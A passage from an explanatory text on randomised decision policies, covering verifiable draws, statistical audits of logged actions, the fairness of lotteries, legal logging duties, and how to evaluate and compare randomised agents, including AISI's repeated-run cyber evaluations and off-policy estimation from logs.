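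Revealing the secret exposes every draw that depends on it. A verifiable random function avoids this. The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a public key. For an input such as "run 212, decision 17", the secret key produces one number that looks random, together with a short proof. Anyone with the public key can use the proof to confirm that this is the only valid number for that input, but can't compute the number for decision 18. The operator can reveal the number for one disputed decision without making later patrols predictable. However, the operator can compute its own numbers in advance, so the inputs should include a public number released later or be fixed before the operator knows the cases.

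The State Department could combine several of these methods by committing to its software and its list of applications, taking part of the seed from an outside source, and then publishing a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic proof would show that the committed program, run on the committed list, yields the announced winners, without revealing anything about the other applicants. The proof would not rule out invented names on the list.

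Cryptography is hard for the public to follow, and a physical draw may persuade more people. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* deals with citizens' assemblies, whose organisers choose members at random to advise on policy. Existing algorithms for choosing a fair panel are opaque, so the paper proposes that organisers first select a set of possible panels and then draw one, with each panel equally likely. They could hold the draw in public with numbered balls. Ten balls would also be enough for a rule with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

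### Testing logged actions against stated probabilities

If nobody fixed the draws in advance, the auditor can still compare many logged actions with their probabilities. Suppose a policy should choose A with probability 0.50. In 780 decisions, the expected number of A's is 390, with a standard deviation of √(780 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 14. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm if the count is more than 1.96 standard deviations, or about 27, away from 390. If the true probability is 0.50, the test raises a false alarm about one time in 20. If it is 0.55, the expected count is 429 and the test raises an alarm about 80% of the time. Detecting a true probability of 0.525 with the same reliability takes about 3,100 decisions, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

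The probability of A may differ from one decision to the next. Let *p*ᵢ be its stated probability at decision *i*, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the policy chose A and 0 otherwise. For an honest log with many decisions,

*Z* = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) / √(Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ))

lies outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. The test works even though a robot's actions affect what it sees later, because each new draw should have its stated probability whatever came before.

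Errors in different rows of the policy table can cancel out. Suppose A should have probability 0.2 under one observation and 0.7 under another, and the log has 400 decisions under each. The expected counts of A are 80 and 280. If the actual counts are 110 and 250, the total matches the expected total and *Z* is 0, but testing the rows separately gives 3.75 and −3.27. The auditor should therefore test each row, with a stricter threshold. When the policy has been followed correctly, ten tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm in 40% of logs, while ten tests at the 0.5% level do so in about 5%.

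Counting actions also misses patterns over time. If A and B alternate perfectly, the log contains the right share of each, but the action changes 779 times in 780 decisions. With a fair coin, it would change about 390 times.

Occasional abuse is hard to find in this way. An operator who makes up to three draws in one decision out of 20 raises the overall share of preferred outcomes from 50% to only 51.9%, which takes about 5,600 decisions to detect with the same reliability. If the auditor can guess which cases the operator had an interest in, a dozen of them may be enough, because the share of preferred outcomes in those cases is 87.5%. The auditor has to choose the cases without looking at their outcomes.

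Such tests can also reveal honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in a service run by the AI company Anthropic that systematically kept the most likely tokens from appearing. The bug went undetected for weeks and caused errors such as Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts.

None of these tests can prove a breach from a single action just because it was unlikely, since an action with a probability of 0.01 should occur about once in 100 decisions. A single action proves a breach only if the policy gave it zero probability.

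### Like cases with different outcomes

Suppose two people send in identical applications, and an honest draw accepts one and rejects the other. Critics object that like cases deserve like treatment, and nobody can give the rejected applicant a reason that doesn't apply equally to the accepted one. Some researchers on fairness in machine learning make a related objection to accidental variation. They consider it unfair to choose arbitrarily among equally accurate models that give different predictions for the same person, and they want developers to reduce the disagreement or make no prediction for that person.

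*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) defends lotteries using the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something a person is owed out of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome regards as the next best thing to the kidney. He adds that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim surely deserves some chance, so he favours a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims. With claims of 0.6 and 0.5, the chances would be about 55% and 45%, whereas a ranking would always choose the first patient.

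They also argue that a score may be wrong, and that always choosing the highest one treats it as certain. When many employers use the same scoring system, they also reject the same people. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of the hundred largest US companies use one vendor's hiring tools. Suppose ten employers each interview 20% of the same applicants. If all ten use the same ranking, 80% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If each holds a separate lottery with equal chances, about 11% get none. However, employers using lotteries may miss better candidates if the scores are informative.

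The dispute is about whether equal treatment means equal chances or equal outcomes. With one kidney and two patients, the outcomes can be equal only if neither gets it, so a lottery offers as much equality as the situation allows. This defence of lotteries depends on scarcity. An agency with enough money to pay every eligible claimant can't use it to justify refusing some of them by lot.

Two applicants may look identical in the data but differ in need. This aliasing alone doesn't justify a lottery, because if each decision stands alone, some fixed rule does at least as well as any lottery. Randomising can raise the total benefit when decisions affect each other, as in Williams and Singh's job queue, where sending every similar job to the same server filled it up. A clinic that randomly splits similar patients between two doctors could give the same reason, but it would still have to explain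 why it doesn't look at the waiting times.

If the operator makes a fresh draw for each application, people can also improve their odds by applying repeatedly. Someone with a 30% chance each time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five applications. The operator can prevent this by computing the draw from a secret key and the applicant's identity, so that the same person always gets the same answer. Two similar applicants can still get different answers. This method would not suit the hall robot, which needs a fresh draw on every visit.

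### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, health care and critical infrastructure, according to Verma and colleagues. Article 12 requires that these systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. It doesn't mention seeds or action probabilities, so a log kept to satisfy it may not be enough to replay a draw. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects. A randomised policy with a stable success rate can perform consistently in this sense, since neither article requires the same input to always produce the same output.

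The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Zhou and colleagues take a stricter view of financial systems, concluding that a system can't satisfy audit requirements unless its outputs are reproducible under controlled conditions. But they also note that the Act leaves standards bodies to define how much variation is acceptable. An operator who logs the seed and can replay each draw would come close to meeting even their standard.

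The *Enable AI auditing* statement in Australia's technical standard for AI in government requires agencies to make their systems auditable from end to end. It suggests logging inputs, outputs, the system version and every modification, including who made it and why. For models, it describes reproducibility as similar performance on the same data, which is a weaker condition than identical outputs.

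A duty to give reasons may restrict randomness more than a duty to keep logs does. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were refused. A lender that decided by weighted lottery could explain an applicant's probability of approval, but the draw would be its only reason for refusing that applicant and accepting an identical one.

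## Evaluating a randomised policy by repeated runs

Before deploying a system, an evaluator usually runs it on a set of test cases and counts the successes. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, one run per case is enough, because a second run would give the same result. With a randomised policy, the result can vary between runs. Suppose the corridor robot passes a test if it reaches the goal within 20 steps. It does so in 86% of runs, so two evaluators who each run the test once will get different results about 24% of the time.

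An evaluator with an accurate model could calculate the 86% directly. Many systems have no such model, so the evaluator has to estimate the success rate by repeating the test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of language-model coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software faults. Within a single configuration, the share of faults repaired differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs. A developer who runs a new version once and reports a gain of two points may have been lucky.

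### Where the variation comes from

A test score can vary because of the policy's random draws, chance in the environment, or the choice of test cases. Repeating a case shows the variation due to the policy and the environment, but not the variation due to the choice of cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses "prediction noise" for the variation between answers to one question and "data noise" for the variation due to the choice of questions. Their variances add up to the total variance.

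Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the formula for an average score. Let *M* be the number of cases, *N* the number of runs per case and ρ the probability of success on a case. Let τ² be the variance of ρ between cases. If the cases are independent draws from the population of interest, the variance of the average score is

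(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/*N*) / *M*,

where E means the average over cases. More runs per case shrink only the second term, while more cases shrink both.

Suppose the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that τ² = 1/12 and the average of ρ(1 − ρ) is 1/6. An evaluator who can do 400 runs could divide them in several ways. The standard error below is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

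| Cases | Runs per case | Standard error for all cases of this kind | Standard error for the tested cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.068 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

If the evaluator wants only an overall average, one run on each of 400 cases is the best choice. But a single run per case can't show which cases the policy handles reliably. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that one coding agent attempted 32 test points five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall score hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100.

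Evaluators sometimes treat repeated runs of the same case as new cases. In a simulated example with 20 cases and 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu find that this gives a standard error of 0.025, while the correct calculation gives 0.073.

In a simulator, the evaluator can also separate the policy's draws from chance in the environment by fixing one and varying the other. Suppose a robot goes east with probability 0.6 and west with probability 0.4, and a crate blocks the east passage in 20% of runs. The robot fails only if it goes east when the crate is there, so it succeeds with probability 0.88, and the variance of one result is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.106. The average variance is 0.048 when the crate's position is fixed and 0.096 when the robot's choice is fixed. These add up to more than 0.106 because failure depends on the robot's choice and the crate's position together, and the variance from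 this interaction is included in both figures. The evaluator should therefore report both results instead of dividing the variance into two shares.

An evaluator comparing two policies should give both the same cases, because hard cases then lower both scores. Wang illustrates the benefit with models that answer about half of 164 programming questions correctly. If each model answers a separate set of questions once, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. If both answer the same questions many times, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

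### How many runs an evaluator needs

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction *p* of runs. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Any policy with a failure rate above this bound would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

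| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even when a policy succeeds in every run, the upper bound on its failure probability stays above zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of the standard error is zero when every run succeeds or every run fails, although the true probability may be neither 1 nor 0. An evaluator who reports a failure rate of "0% ± 0%" after ten successful runs therefore understates the uncertainty, since a policy that fails one time in five would succeed in all ten 11% of the time.

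Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs on average, an evaluator has a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 runs, a 63% chance in 10,000 and a 95% chance in about 30,000. A fleet of robots that makes 50,000 trips a week would show the same behaviour about five times a week. If the behaviour comes from an action that the policy table lists with a small probability, reading the table is much quicker than running the policy until the action appears.

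The evaluator should choose the number of runs in advance and count every one. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. But if its developer can repeat the whole test up to ten times and submit the best result, the chance of a clean record rises to about 40%. A single failure doesn't have to end the test. With one failure in *n* runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so keeping it at 1% requires about 470 runs instead of 300.

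These figures also assume that the runs are independent and resemble deployment. If the software starts every run with the same seed, 30,000 runs in a repeatable simulator will be identical. Testing too few distinct cases causes a similar problem. If a policy fails only in a situation that makes up 2% of its work, there is a 55% chance that none of 30 randomly chosen cases will include that situation, however often the evaluator repeats each case.

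### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer networks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

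The success rate doubled, but ten attempts say little about either rate. For an observed success rate *p̂* in *n* runs, the 95% Wilson interval runs between the two values of

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96. Unlike the simpler interval based on the standard error alone, it doesn't shrink to a point when every run has the same result. It gives about 11–60% for 3 successes in 10 and 31–83% for 6 in 10. The two intervals overlap widely. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large, in either direction, could appear up to about 26% of the time, depending on that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint.

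The scores on "The Last Ones" are only weak evidence of a difference between the checkpoints, but they don't show that the two are equal. The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. Given this second result, the newer checkpoint's higher score on "The Last Ones" probably reflects a real improvement, as AISI concludes.

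OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the earlier checkpoint. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who argue that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Two scores of 3 in 10 don't show whether they are right, because the scores are compatible with true success rates that differ by as much as 36 percentage points. The average number of steps completed uses more of the information in each run. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting only complete attacks would partly hide this difference.

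These models' behaviour varies because tokens are sampled at random and because the simulated environment involves chance, not because anyone randomised it to cope with aliasing. Small differences at the start can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of a coding agent on the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then tried different solutions. But an evaluator who sees only successes and failures needs the same statistics whatever the reason for the randomness.

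AISI also estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that each model can complete with 80% reliability. To calculate the uncertainty, it resamples both the tasks and the runs of each task 1,000 times, so the range of estimates reflects the choice of tasks as well as the variation between runs. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six in every run. Repeating them would add almost no information, so AISI needs more and longer tasks.

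### Testing the policy that will be deployed

Always choosing the policy's most likely action gives a repeatable result without repeated runs, but it tests a different policy from the one deployed. In the corridor, the most likely action is always "right", so the tested robot never reaches the goal, while the deployed robot reaches it within 50 steps in 99.4% of runs. Repeating this test 1,000 times would make the evaluator wrongly confident that the success rate was below 0.3%.

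This kind of test can also make a dangerous policy look safe, as in the game Crazy Climber. In the corridor with the stairwell, a robot that always goes right never falls, but the deployed robot falls in 71% of runs.

Engineers commonly train a policy with randomness and then deploy a deterministic version, because randomised controllers often don't meet industrial standards of reliability, safety and traceability (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*). During training, the exploration noise is centred on a chosen action. For deployment, the engineers switch the noise off and keep that action.

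The same paper proves a bound on how much this changes the expected return. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of *d* action dimensions, the difference is at most

*L*√*d* σ,

where *L* measures how strongly the return responds to changes in the actions. For a robot arm with four motors, *L* = 5 and σ = 0.1, switching off the noise changes the return by at most 1. Reducing σ to 0.01 lowers the bound to 0.1, but less noise also means less exploration, so training can slow down or settle on a poor policy.

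The bound assumes that the agent sees the state, that its actions are continuous quantities such as force, and that small changes in an action have small effects. The corridor meets none of these conditions. There is no action halfway between left and right, and the robot's randomness is not noise around a good fixed rule. An engineer can still deploy the deterministic version of a policy, provided the evaluator tests that version.

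Evaluators of language models make a similar substitution when they test a model at temperature 0 even though it will run at a higher temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the effect in two models, using the same agent software for both.

| Model | Faults repaired at the usual temperature | Faults repaired at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% (temperature 1.0) | 20.4% |
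| Devstral-2 | 63.5% (temperature 0.2) | 63.8% |

For DeepSWE-preview, testing at temperature 0 would understate performance by 11 percentage points. For Devstral-2, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so an evaluator can't apply one standard correction to every model. Wang notes that lowering the temperature changes the average being measured, while averaging over repeated answers reduces noise without changing that average.

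Evaluations at temperature 0 also need to be repeated. DeepSWE-preview's ten scores at that setting ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%, because of the same kinds of numerical nondeterminism that make language models hard to replay. Shimao and colleagues found that repeated runs of five-model committees, deliberating for 20 rounds, diverged about as quickly at temperature 0 as at 0.7.

### Success on average and success every time

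If a policy succeeds in 90% of runs, the probability that eight independent runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The average success rate is the right measure for estimating how many of a thousand deliveries will arrive. But someone who relies on a robot for eight deliveries a day, and loses the day's work if one fails, needs to know the probability that all eight succeed.

Researchers who test language-model agents call this probability pass^*k*, where *k* is the number of runs that must all succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs on a task, the standard estimate is

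C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all such choices that contain only successes. A related measure, pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits tasks where someone can check the results and keep a good one, but it says little about a robot whose failures do damage.

The pass^*k* estimate is right on average, but a single test can be far off when *n* is not much larger than *k*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent with 8 successes in 10 runs, for which the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. It describes this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. At that rate, a ten-run test would give an estimate of 0 about 32% of the time and an estimate of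 1 about 11% of the time.

Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* has the opposite problem. In this example it gives 17% when the agent succeeds exactly 8 times, but it averages 29% over many ten-run tests. Milletarì and Kundu explain that chance variation pushes such estimates upwards, because a lucky test raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The evaluator can reduce both problems by using many more than *k* runs.

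The evaluator has to calculate pass^*k* for each task and then take the average, because agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^*k* scores. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while another might always succeed on 90% of the tasks and always fail on the rest. Both average 90%, but the first agent's pass^8 score is 43% and the second's is 90%.

Recent agents fall between these extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts each at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. It describes each task as a POMDP because the agent can't see the company's whole database or the simulated customer's private information.

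| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success in each attempt at every task, it would complete only about 0.03% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. It actually did so on 47.5% of them, so most of its successes come from tasks it almost always completes. Kimi-K3's average success rate is 9 points lower, but its share of tasks completed every time is 30 points lower. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, and its results varied between attempts on more than three quarters of them.

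*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks in the same way into those an agent always, sometimes or never completes. These categories are easy to understand but depend on the number of runs. A task that an agent completes 90% of the time would give mixed results in 41% of five-run tests and 88% of twenty-run tests. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five times on 108 professional tasks and found that 18–46% of the tasks, depending on the agent, moved between pass, partial success and failure. An auditor should compare such percentages only between tests with the same number of runs.

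Runs can also differ in more than whether they succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistent outcomes from consistent paths and consistent use of resources. Without a time limit, the corridor robot's outcome is consistent, because it reaches the goal with probability 1. But its path changes from run to run, and it may take 3 steps or more than 50. This variation matters to someone who pays for the robot's battery or has to check its route against a rule.

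### Estimating another policy from old logs

Randomisation means testing takes more runs, but it also produces data that a deterministic policy can't. For example, if a robot sometimes goes west instead of always going east, an evaluator can learn what happens when it goes west. If the robot's log also contains the action probabilities, the evaluator can use it to estimate the return of a policy that nobody has deployed.

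The method, importance weighting, gives more weight to runs that the new policy would produce more often than the old one. If π is the old policy and π′ the new one, the weight of a run is

*w* = ∏ₜ π′(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ) / π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ).

The estimated return of the new policy over *n* logged runs is then

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*G*ᵢ,

where *G*ᵢ is the return of run *i*.

Suppose the old policy chooses once per trip, going east with probability 0.6 and west with probability 0.4. In 100 trips, the robot succeeded on 45 of 60 trips east and 10 of 40 trips west, so the old policy's success rate was 55%. A new policy would go east with probability 0.8, so each eastward trip has a weight of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and each westward trip a weight of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The new policy's estimated success rate is (45 × 1.33 + 10 × 0.5)/100, or 65%.

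The log doesn't record which of the look-alike halls the robot was in, but the evaluator doesn't need to know. Only the action probabilities in the formula for a run's probability depend on the policy. When the evaluator divides the run's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, the factors that depend on the hidden states cancel, so the ratio is the same for every sequence of hidden states that could have produced the log.

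The new policy can have a memory or a clock, as long as the log contains everything it would have used. In the corridor, about 142 of every 1,000 runs of the deployed robot begin with "right, left, right". A new robot that used a clock to follow this list would produce only runs that begin this way. Each such run in the log therefore gets a weight of 1/0.142, or 7.04, and all other runs get zero. All 142 runs reach the goal in three steps, so the owner can estimate from the log, before building the new robot, that its chance of doing so is 142 × 7.04/1,000, or 100%.

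If 150 runs had begun that way, the same calculation would have given 106%, which is impossible for a probability. The evaluator can avoid this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. That usually makes the estimate steadier, but it adds a small bias that shrinks as the log grows.

Three conditions have to hold. The old policy must have given a positive probability to every action the new one might take, because weighting can't make up for missing data. The environment must not have changed since the robot recorded the log. The old actions must have depended only on the logged observations and the random draws. If an operator sometimes took over and steered west after seeing a trolley the robot couldn't detect, westward trips would be more common when a trolley was there. The old action probabilities would then depend on the hidden state, which would no longer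 cancel.

Even when these conditions hold, the method works poorly for long runs. A run's weight is a product with one factor per decision, so small differences between the policies multiply. The weights average 1 over many runs, but as runs get longer, most weights shrink towards zero and a few become very large, so the estimate depends mainly on those few. For the change from 0.6 to 0.8 above, the average squared weight is 0.8²/0.6 + 0.2²/0.4 = 1.167 for one decision and 1.167 to the power *T* for *T* decisions of the same kind. Dividing the number of logged runs by this average gives roughly how many runs with the new policy would be equally informative.

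| Decisions per run | Average squared weight | Equivalent number of new runs from 10,000 logged ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 8,571 |
| 10 | 4.67 | 2,141 |
| 20 | 21.8 | 458 |
| 50 | 2,225 | 4 |

With 50 decisions per run, a log of 10,000 runs is therefore about as informative as four new runs. The evaluator can get somewhat more from the log by weighting each reward only by the decisions made before it, since later decisions can't have affected it. Choosing a new policy closer to the old one helps more. Going east with probability 0.65 instead of 0.8 keeps the average squared weight at 1.68 after 50 decisions, so the same log would be about as informative as 6,000 new runs.
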